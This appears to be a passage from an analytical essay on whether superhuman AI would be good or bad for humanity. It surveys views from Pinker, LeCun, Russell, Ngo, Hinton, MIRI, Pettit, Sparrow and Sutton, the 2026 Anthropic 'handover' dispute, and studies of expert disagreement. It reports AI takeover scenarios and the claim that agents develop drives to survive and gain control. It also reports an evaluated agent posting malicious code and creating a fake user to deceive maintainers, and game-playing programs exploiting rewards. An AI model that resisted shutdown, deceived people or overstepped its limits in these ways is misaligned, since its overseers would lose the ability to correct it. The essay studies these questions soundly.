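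Pinker's (2026) essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* then opened with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In the forecast's darker ending, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment, and kills them with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker put this under the heading "Really? Really?" The story may well be far-fetched, but the argument about evolution doesn't answer it, because the AI kills people for being in its way and needs no evolved urge to dominate.

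### Correcting AI as it develops

Engineers may be able to fix an AI's faults as they go, even if they can't be sure of giving it the right goals at the first attempt. Pinker expects this because engineers develop AI in small steps, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety, as they do with any other technology.

In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker extends the point from engineers to whole societies. He argues that laws, norms and institutions carry information about what is going wrong back to the people who can change it. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned Pinker's class of graduate students not to work on speech recognition, saying its only conceivable use was government surveillance. The technology arrived, and free countries mostly used it for other things. Pinker adds that Enlightenment thinkers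 were jailed and guillotined in the age of quills and inkwells, and that freedom of thought has depended almost entirely on norms and institutions rather than technology. This is decent evidence about tools, which don't act unless somebody uses them, but weaker evidence about machines that can plan for themselves, since nobody has had to write laws for those until recently.

LeCun's main argument is gradual correction. *Why They Disagree* describes his reasoning on Lex Fridman's podcast about AI that tries to manipulate people. He said that in the future, such an AI would be talking to its target's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would block the attack like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and he notes that new technologies have always provoked countermeasures.

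The same paper compares LeCun with Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what present AI can do, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy says that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but not from an existential catastrophe.

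LeCun's spam filter depends on the answers to both questions. It works if the defending AI is as capable as the attacking one and acts in the user's interest. It may fail if one system becomes far more capable than the others, or if all the assistants share a fault because companies trained them in similar ways.

Recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, haven't changed LeCun's mind. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed companies that don't understand cybersecurity for building leaky test environments.

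LeCun could be right about the cause, but his explanation is a problem for the argument that AI without bad motives would be safe. If he is right, agents with no wish to dominate anyone broke into another company's systems simply by pursuing their task. Better-built test environments would have stopped them. It is harder to say whether such environments would stop a system that is better at finding leaks than its makers are at closing them.

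LeCun told an audience in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to the Korean news story *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that present AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development.

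That exception is large because researchers use mathematics and software to build AI, so progress in those two fields could speed up progress in the rest. The comparison with jets also includes a condition, "with proper safety standards". Flying became safe because engineers investigated crashes and changed their designs, and enough people remained after each crash to learn from it. Gradual correction therefore supports a good outcome if failures come early, people notice them, and none is too large to survive. This is a reason to think that people can make AI safe, not that AI is harmless by default.

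### Trading with something better at everything

Even an AI with no wish to harm people might have no use for them. Defenders of cooperation respond with a principle that the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because the gains depend on what each gives up to make a product.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 tools or 50 meals, and a human can make one tool or one meal. For every meal the AI cooks, it gives up two tools that it could have made in the same time. The human gives up only one. So at any price between one and two tools a meal, both do better if the human cooks and the AI makes tools. At 1.5 tools a meal, it works out like this:

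| | Without trade | With trade | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human with an hour to spend, who wants tools | Makes 1 tool | Cooks a meal and sells it for 1.5 tools | Half a tool, or 30 minutes' work |
| An AI that wants a meal | Cooks it, giving up 2 tools | Buys it for 1.5 tools | Half a tool, or 18 seconds' work |

A human who is worse than an AI at two jobs still has something worth selling to it. The AI would also lose something by going to war, and the abilities that would help it win would make peace easier. For example, an AI that needed more energy might find a source that people weren't using. Humans could exterminate bees if they tried hard enough, but they benefit more from keeping them to pollinate crops.

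The arithmetic is sound, but Ricardo's principle assumes that each side keeps what it has, so it shows only that trade is better than no trade, not that it is better than theft. In the example, the AI trades 54 seconds of its work for a meal. If it could take the meal, or the kitchen, with less effort, it would gain more by taking. People respect each other's property partly because they are roughly equal in strength and can call the police, but human strength and the police might not deter a superhuman AI.

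Trade also sets no floor under wages, even if the AI never steals anything. The AI will give at most two tools for a meal, because cooking one itself means making two fewer tools, so a human who cooks for ten hours can earn at most 20 tools. Suppose the land and energy that keep one person alive for a day would let the AI make 30 more tools. The AI could always outbid the human for them. Each meal sold would still benefit both sides, but the wage wouldn't buy enough to live on. Similarly, after tractors arrived, working horses could still do some jobs, but fewer and fewer of those jobs paid for their feed. A person who owned the land could live comfortably by renting it to the AI, but only as long as the AI respected their ownership.

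The AI also gains little, saving 18 seconds a meal. If ordering, waiting for and checking the meal took the AI longer than that, it would do better to cook the meal itself. A more capable AI would save even less.

Fear could also prevent a bargain that both sides wanted. Rendall and colleagues describe humans who worry that an AI will gain power over them, and an AI that expects they may try to shut it down. Each then has a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. Promises that neither side could break would solve this, but nobody yet knows how to make an AI's promise binding.

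Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which intelligence might lead to better treatment of people: cooperation for gain, a lasting benevolent disposition, and valuing human welfare for its own sake. An AI that cooperates only for gain will stop when cooperation no longer benefits it. Fox and Shulman conclude that none of the three is enough, or likely to arise in a highly intelligent AI, unless people design for it.

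So the argument from trade supports the view that such an AI would be good for people, not merely neutral, as long as people can earn enough to live on by selling something and the AI can't easily take what it wants. Those conditions look realistic if the AI is slightly more capable than people, but much less secure if it is far more capable.

### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

Müller notes that anyone who argues that superintelligence would be dangerous must assume that it doesn't imply benevolence, and that this assumption conflicts with the Kantian tradition in ethics. Kantians have held that more rational agents tend to understand better what is moral and to be better able to act on it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett think people often assume something similar to the Kantian view, without saying so, when they expect a more capable AI system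 to be a safer one.

The philosopher Leonard Dung examines two versions of this idea in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) and rejects both. He grants that the idea has some appeal, and his summary of the paper cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were enthusiastic Nazis. Whatever makes most scientists decent may also come from what they share with other humans rather than from their intelligence.

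On one version of this view, moral ability is part of general ability. The philosopher Peter Railton points to psychopaths, who have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones, and suggests that learning what matters morally and learning about the world in general depend on each other. If so, engineers might be unable to build a highly intelligent system without moral sensitivity, or to remove that sensitivity without damaging the system's other abilities. Müller and Michael Cannon add that humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so an AI that outdid humans at every kind of thinking could too, and should see that turning the world into paperclips isn't worthwhile.

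Dung replies that knowing what is right is different from wanting to do it. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers ever and still care only about paperclips. It could reconsider its goal, but it would have no reason to change it, because it would judge the change by its present goal, and a change would usually mean fewer paperclips.

The obvious objection is that people do change their deepest goals after reflection. Dung answers that the closest human equivalent to an AI's final goal may be a basic drive such as hunger, which nobody reasons themselves out of. This isn't entirely convincing, since people have starved themselves to death for a cause. His better answer is that an AI's goals may come from a training process that works independently of its reasoning, so the AI need not resemble humans in this respect.

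The other version comes from the philosophy of ethics, and the mathematician Olle Häggström has set it out. It needs three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. A clever enough mind can discover them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).

A superintelligence would then know what was right and be motivated to do it. Both premises have many supporters. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the field accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

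Dung argues that even the strongest internalism wouldn't protect anyone. Internalists accept that some people can discuss morality expertly and feel no pull to act on it. They say that such people aren't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because they use words like "ought" without fully meaning them. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would say that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it would still have killed everyone.

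In reinforcement learning, engineers reward a system for some results and not others, and Dung observes that they can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they choose. Programs for playing video games, for example, have learned to go round in circles forever because doing so earned points. But Dung leaves open whether just any reward could train the skills needed for a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards could, then intelligence does limit goals to some extent, and Railton could still be partly right.

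The limits might not favour morality, however. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that selection favours goals that lead an agent to become more intelligent and keep its options open. On this account, if all minds end up with the same goal, it will be the growth of intelligence rather than human morality or making paperclips.

Rendall and colleagues cite Ben Goertzel, a veteran researcher in artificial general intelligence, as suggesting that a superintelligence might pursue the values people would embrace if they were impartial and ideally rational. They answer that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would agree on any such values, and that an AI might recognise them without acting on them. Goertzel still calls the thesis that superhuman AI would kill everyone "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI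 Slowdown”* (2026).

If greater intelligence did bring better values, superhuman AI would be good by default, not neutral. Dung's replies show that nobody can count on this, but they don't show that a superintelligence would probably be bad. Even an AI with excellent values might not be good for humanity if it also weighed the interests of other beings. An impartial AI might give the suffering of farm animals far more weight than most people do, and change human life accordingly. Dung adds in a footnote that if human extinction were morally good, a moral superintelligence might bring it about, and that we probably ought not to resist in that case.

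## The view that the capability gap is itself the danger

Pinker, LeCun and Goertzel argue about what a superhuman AI would want, while others focus on what it could do. They think a large capability gap is dangerous whenever it appears, because humans would have to accept whatever the AI did.

The view that the capability gap is itself the danger can mean two things. Some people predict that the gap will lead to harm, such as human extinction. Others say the gap is a harm in itself, even if the AI is kind, because people would live at its mercy. The difference is like one between two neighbours who live below a dam. One fears that the dam will burst. The other thinks it is sound, but objects that the company upstream could open the gates whenever it liked and nobody could stop it. Sixty years without a flood would reassure the first neighbour, but the second would still object because the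 company would still have that power.

### Gorillas, a second species and a five-year-old

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. He calls this the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but people are better at planning, cooperating and making tools, so gorillas' future now depends on people, and gorillas have no say in it. This doesn't require anyone to hate gorillas. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than a thousand because people chose to protect them, while other gorilla populations have collapsed because people hunted them and cleared their forests.

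The comparison fails in one respect that favours us, because engineers have some influence over what an AI tries to do, whereas gorillas didn't design humans. Russell's own solution depends on that difference. He wants engineers to build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before acting, and to let people switch it off, since the person doing so may have information it lacks.

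The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo turned the comparison into an explicit argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than people at the tasks by which people keep that control, and don't want to obey, humans might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo calls this the second species argument and breaks it into four claims:

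1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo judged each claim on the assumption that the ones before it were true. He was most confident that people would build such AIs and least confident that the AIs would pursue large-scale goals. The claim about goals looks more plausible than it did in 2020, because companies now run AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. But an assigned long task is not the same as a large-scale goal of the agent's own.

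At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that any smart AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, according to Fortune (2025). The only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother and her baby, so he wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts instead of trying to dominate it.

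At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that nature offers few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that Hinton compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. Hinton also admitted that for most of his career he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people.

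Human societies contain some examples of less intelligent people controlling more intelligent ones. A minister with no scientific training can direct a department full of physicists, and voters can dismiss a government of people cleverer than they are. But the physicists need their salaries, obey the same laws as the minister and aren't much more intelligent. None of this has to be true of a superhuman AI, so these cases don't refute Hinton.

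### How the gap would lead to harm

People who predict harm mostly rely on some version of this argument:

1. Where one party is far abler than another, the abler one decides what happens to both.
2. A superhuman AI's goals need not include our good.
3. If they don't, people may come to harm as a side effect of whatever the AI is doing.
4. The first serious failure may leave nobody able to try again.

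The first premise holds only if the gap is large. *The Problem* (2024) gives reasons to expect that it would be. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. MIRI's researchers see no reason for AI to stall near the human level. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but a company can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

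These are good reasons to think that AI wouldn't stop at our level, but weaker evidence that it would get its way. A Go program can play millions of practice games against itself because it has the complete rules, but nobody has the complete rules of a war or an economy. How much power ability brings is a separate matter, as is the record of earlier encounters between unequal peoples.

The second premise rests on the orthogonality thesis. Hinton says that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are "two very different things". People who predict harm don't need to show that an AI would be malicious, since indifference would be enough.

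The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a well-known illustration of harm through indifference while answering questions on Reddit in 2015. He said the real risk with AI was competence rather than malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if the project will flood an anthill, "too bad for the ants".

Pinker's argument about evolution doesn't apply to this example. His argument about understanding orders is more relevant, and Hinton partly accepts it. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes Hinton's example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Hinton said a moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people had asked because they wanted a better world to live in. But he added that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they have,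 not to protect our well-being.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano, who spoke with Hinton in Toronto, described a small real case. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's maintainers got in its way, it created a fake user to persuade them that its request was reasonable. Nothing in Christiano's account suggests that the agent bore the maintainers any ill will; they were blocking its task.

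Hawking's anthill example omits that engineers sometimes change their plans for animals. In England, a developer who finds great crested newts on a site may have to pay to move them to another pond before building. Society cares about newts only a little, but that is enough to protect them when doing so takes little effort. Similarly, an AI that gave human survival even a small weight might leave people alive if that barely interfered with its other goals. Hawking's example therefore works only if the AI gives people practically no weight, or if sparing them would interfere a lot with its goals. Even if people were spared, they could, like the newts, have no say in where they live.

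Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think an AI built with present methods would give people practically no weight. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers grow an AI through training rather than craft it, and that training for one kind of behaviour can produce quite different wants. They compare this to how evolution favoured a liking for energy-rich food in humans, who then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. They conclude that an AI with strange goals would nearly always have a better use for the resources needed to keep people as workers, trading partners or pets.

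Yudkowsky and Soares also make the strongest case that there may be no second try. They compare building a superintelligence to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they can't reach it to repair it after launch. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars orbiter because one team used imperial units and another used metric. With AI, all the early tests are on systems too weak to escape human control, and the test that matters is on a system strong enough to do so. That system would face a situation none of its predecessors had, because its disobedience could succeed.

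This is a reply to Agar and LeCun, who expect people to correct AI's faults as it develops. They could answer that AI, unlike a probe, may have no launch day, and that if abilities grow slowly and many rival systems exist at each stage, some will misbehave while they are still weak enough to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds only if there is a point after which people can't recover, and if good behaviour before that point is a poor guide to behaviour after it. If AI improves in small steps, that point may be hard to see, but it could still exist.

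### Whether the gap is enough

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) also calls superhuman AI a second species. He says it would be inherently uncontrollable, because people can't control what they can't understand or predict. But he thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence with autonomy and generality, and that an AI with only one or two of these could be a powerful and safe tool.

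None of these writers thinks that a gap in intelligence would kill people regardless of the AI's goals. They name different conditions that would also have to be met.

| Who | What makes the gap harmful | What could prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | The machine pursues a fixed objective that leaves out something people value | Machines that are unsure what people want and defer to them |
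| Ngo | The AIs are autonomous agents, and their large-scale goals conflict with ours | Goals that don't conflict, or AIs that don't pursue goals on that scale |
| Hinton | The AI's main concern is not our well-being | An AI that cares about people as a mother does about her baby |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, with MIRI | The AI has the wrong goals, which they think present methods will almost certainly produce | Nobody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods |
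| Aguirre | The AI is also autonomous and general | Limits on computing power, and tools in place of agents |

Hinton told Channel 4 News that a superintelligence would have many ways to get rid of us "if it wanted to", and that it would be a real problem if it saw us as an obstacle, as Kennedy reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026). The capability gap would make this possible, but the AI would also need goals that gave it a reason to do it.

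The capability gap affects how much harm a fault in an AI system can do, not how likely the fault is. Suppose each new system has a one-in-twenty chance of a serious fault in its goals. If people can notice the fault and switch the system off, the likely result is an expensive recall. If the system is capable enough to prevent that, that same one-in-twenty chance is a chance of losing everything.

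So it is fair to call a large gap dangerous, but it does not make harm certain. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction mainly because they think the fault is almost certain. Someone who thought the fault unlikely could accept everything they say about the gap and still expect the AI to be good for people.

People may lose control of their future to an AI even if nothing is wrong with it. In September 2026, Hinton considered a "very benevolent, superintelligent AI" that would push people out of the way only when its mission required it. He thought that an AI so much smarter than us would often take control anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done". Control helps with almost any goal, which is an example of instrumental convergence. Whether people would lose anything important in this case depends on how much self-rule matters.

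### Living at a kind machine's mercy

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to explain what is wrong with having a kind master. He thinks freedom requires more than the absence of interference, which many people consider sufficient. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines domination as having the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that another party is in a position to make. A party with this capacity dominates the other even if it never interferes.

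In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit takes his example from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald, a Norwegian banker, adores his wife, Nora, and lets her do almost anything she likes, though he forbids her to eat macaroons. Under the law and customs of the time, he could forbid her nearly everything else. If he relented about the macaroons, nobody would be interfering with Nora at all, but everything she did would still depend on his good mood. She would have to keep even a nicer husband happy, so she needs rights that don't depend on what her husband is like.

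Pettit doesn't object to all power. A tax office interferes with people every year, but he doesn't count this as domination as long as courts can overrule the office and voters can replace the government that directs it. His suggested test for freedom in his sense is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that if we're lucky, the machines might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow argues that making superintelligence friendly, as most people who worry about it want to do, would not prevent the disaster. An AI that could interfere in human choices without regard to our interests would dominate us however well it behaved, just as kind owners still have power over their pets. He concludes that if AI research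 might lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do that research at all.

Hinton's baby is in much the same position as Sparrow's pets. Its mother gets out of bed when it cries because she cares about it, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and whether it has surgery. A baby eventually grows up and makes those decisions itself, but humans under a maternal AI might never do so. If Hinton's proposal worked, it could save everyone's life without answering Sparrow's objection.

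Sparrow's argument doesn't depend on any claim about the AI's goals, so he comes closer than anyone else in the table to saying that the capability gap alone is dangerous. But he also has to assume that the AI's ability would bring power nobody could check. An adviser much cleverer than the people it advised would not be their master if they could ignore, replace or switch it off.

Someone might also say that a well-built AI, unlike Torvald, could not change its mind. If engineers permanently fixed its concern for people, its power might no longer be arbitrary, and relying on it would be much safer than relying on a husband's moods. But people would have no control over the AI after building it. They would be like citizens under a constitution that nobody can amend, bound by an earlier generation's wishes even after their own had changed.

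In *Freedom, AI, and God* (2025), the philosopher Morgan Luck questions whether domination by a friendly AI would be so terrible, comparing it to rule by God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life at any time, and no court or election could prevent it, so by Pettit's definition God would dominate everybody. Yet few believers regard God's existence as a disaster for humanity, and many find it a comfort. If they are reasonable, being dominated by something wise and good can't be as bad as Sparrow says.

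Believers usually hold that God is good by nature and could not change. An AI's goodness would depend on how a company had trained it, and people might be unable to check whether the training had worked. That makes an AI's rule riskier than God's, but it doesn't answer Luck, who assumes the AI really is friendly.

Luck's comparison shows that domination can be bad without being the worst outcome. Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that medicine can already prevent or treat. If a kind superintelligence would save them, many of their parents would accept its domination. Sparrow identifies a real loss, but he hasn't shown that it outweighs saving that many lives.

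A group can also lose power without its members becoming worse off. European aristocrats lost most of their political power as their countries industrialised, and their descendants live longer and more comfortably than they did. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who let them keep a vote and the protection of the law. Humans who lost power to AI would do as well only if the AI gave them similar rights and they could rely on keeping them.

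Aguirre allows that a second species might treat us well. "But the future would belong to it, not us," he writes. Some people who build AI have apparently accepted this. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently. He would have preferred another outcome, but he thought this one "much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die. His ranking is reasonable, but he didn't count rule by a kind AI as neutral.

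### Whether being succeeded is a loss

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks humanity should prepare to hand over to AI and take pride in it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity or can decide how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time.

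Russell would recognise most of Sutton's argument, since its last step is the gorilla problem, but the two disagree about how to feel about it. Sutton says people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, as parents are proud of children who outdo them. In his view, the universe is moving from a stage in which life copies itself to one in which minds design other minds, and humans began the change.

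Elon Musk has expressed a similar view. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes his October 2026 post that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and called it terrifying.

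Sutton's comparison of AIs to children depends on how AIs replace people. Parents usually lose nothing when their children outlive them, since they would have died anyway, and their children carry on some of what they cared about. An AI that replaced people slowly, after they had lived full lives, might resemble that, but one that killed everyone suddenly would not, whatever it achieved afterward. The comparison also depends on whether AIs can be conscious, which nobody knows. If they felt nothing, no one would be left to enjoy the future, and a parent would have little reason to be proud of it.

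If we judge harm by what is good for humanity, succession that ends humanity is a harm no matter what follows. Sutton could reply that this measure unfairly favours one species. He may be right, but he would then be accepting that people would lose something and arguing that the loss is worth it.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), published by Axios on November 25, cited sources who said a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees thought humanity would hand over authority, and in many cases should, rather than fight to keep control.

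Luck's argument would suggest handing decisions over to AI. Once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide looks irrational, or even unethical. Supporters compare this to driving and say that people should drive less if statistics show that driverless cars are safer. Mills pointed to past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

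Two of Anthropic's rivals had spoken against a handover without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Musk, by contrast, had repeated his old prediction that humans would become "like pet Labradors", very close to Minsky's joke.

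Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient, and that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide things more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-government. This is close to Pettit's position. Axios stood by its report.

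Amodei said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He opposed the first and had mixed views about the second. Mills (2026) quotes his complaint in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that some rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans.

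The two sides' public statements are similar. Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Constantin reports that Amodei used the same words about handing governance to AI. Some people doubt that Amodei meant it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

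The distinction Amodei drew is useful, whatever he privately believes. A passenger in a driverless car trusts a machine with her life, but the car doesn't dominate her, because she can get out and her government can ban it. By Pettit's standard, whether people can take decisions back from AI matters more than how many it makes.

But an AI that takes over enough tasks can end up running a government. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre describes a chief executive whose competitors use AI to make faster and better decisions, so she has to use it too. The AI's advice keeps proving good, until her job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". A general whose enemy uses AI would face the same pressure. Neither of them ever decides to hand over control. Rendall and colleagues see the same danger in competition between states. A country that won a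 race to superintelligence might hope to rule the others, but if it lost control of the AI, the AI would rule instead.

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation that AI will take over this way the "silent consensus" of his industry. In a lecture at Harvard in October, which he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he said people hold it because they think it is inevitable rather than good. "I despise the silent consensus," he told the audience, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

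Ball also offered some evidence against this view. He said that if you had described today's AI to a believer five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than there now is. That is fair evidence about how quickly AI affects society, and it fits Brooks and Narayanan's point that technology spreads slowly. It is weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, because today's systems still need people for much of what they do. Ball accepted that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to "go out the window".

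People could also keep their formal powers but lose the ability to use them. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A parliament might still have the legal right to switch off the AI that ran the country's banks, but its members would be unlikely to vote to do so if none of them knew what would happen next.

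## How far off superhuman AI is, and what distance changes

Harari's forecasts of five years and twenty years are very different. People who disagree about AI risk usually disagree about what will happen and why, and much less often about what would be good for humanity.

### Where the two sides part

Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong tried to find exactly where the arguments diverge. The September 2026 revision of their paper *Why They Disagree* uses the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which ran from 2018 to March 2026 and had guests on every side of the debate. Two language models independently broke down what each guest said about AI risk into conclusions and premises, and a third combined their work. The models labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. Two people then checked 200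 of these chains of reasoning and found nothing invented.

The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. "Neutral" describes the guest's attitude, not the effect the guest predicted. The models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. They counted a clash as a root disagreement if settling the others would not resolve it.

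| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests spent a lot of time on facts but seldom clashed over them. They made few forecasts, but these caused a quarter of the clashes.

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments on each side. Ten guests made the optimists' most common argument, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Twelve made the pessimists' most common argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The first argument is about when superintelligence might arrive, so it doesn't contradict the second, which is about what it would do.

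Podcast guests may agree on values more than the public does, and people often don't state their values. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements from the rest of what a guest said, so they could have missed some conflicts over values. But an earlier study, in which the two sides talked for weeks, also found that they differed mainly in their expectations.

### A century and a thousand years

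In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were experts worried about AI. The other eleven were sceptics, two of them experts and nine of them "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. For eight weeks they read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

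At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

The two groups were much closer when the Institute asked how likely AI was to do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics gave 30%. The worried group's figure was only a third higher than the sceptics', whereas on the question about 2100 it was more than 160 times as high.

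The thousand-year question covered about thirteen times as many years as the 2100 question and counted more outcomes as harm. For the 2100 question, a catastrophe meant extinction, or at least a million years with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Half of humanity could die without meeting that definition. The thousand-year question counted extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in people's own ratings of their well-being to below four out of ten because of misaligned AI, accidents or misuse.

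Because the second question covered both a longer period and a wider range of outcomes, we can't tell from these figures how much of the sceptics' jump from 0.12% to 30% came from the longer period. Two people who both think AI could be harmful might give a low answer to the first question and a high one to the second for different reasons. One might expect AI to kill everyone in 2400, while the other might think AI could never cause extinction but could make life miserable by 2080.

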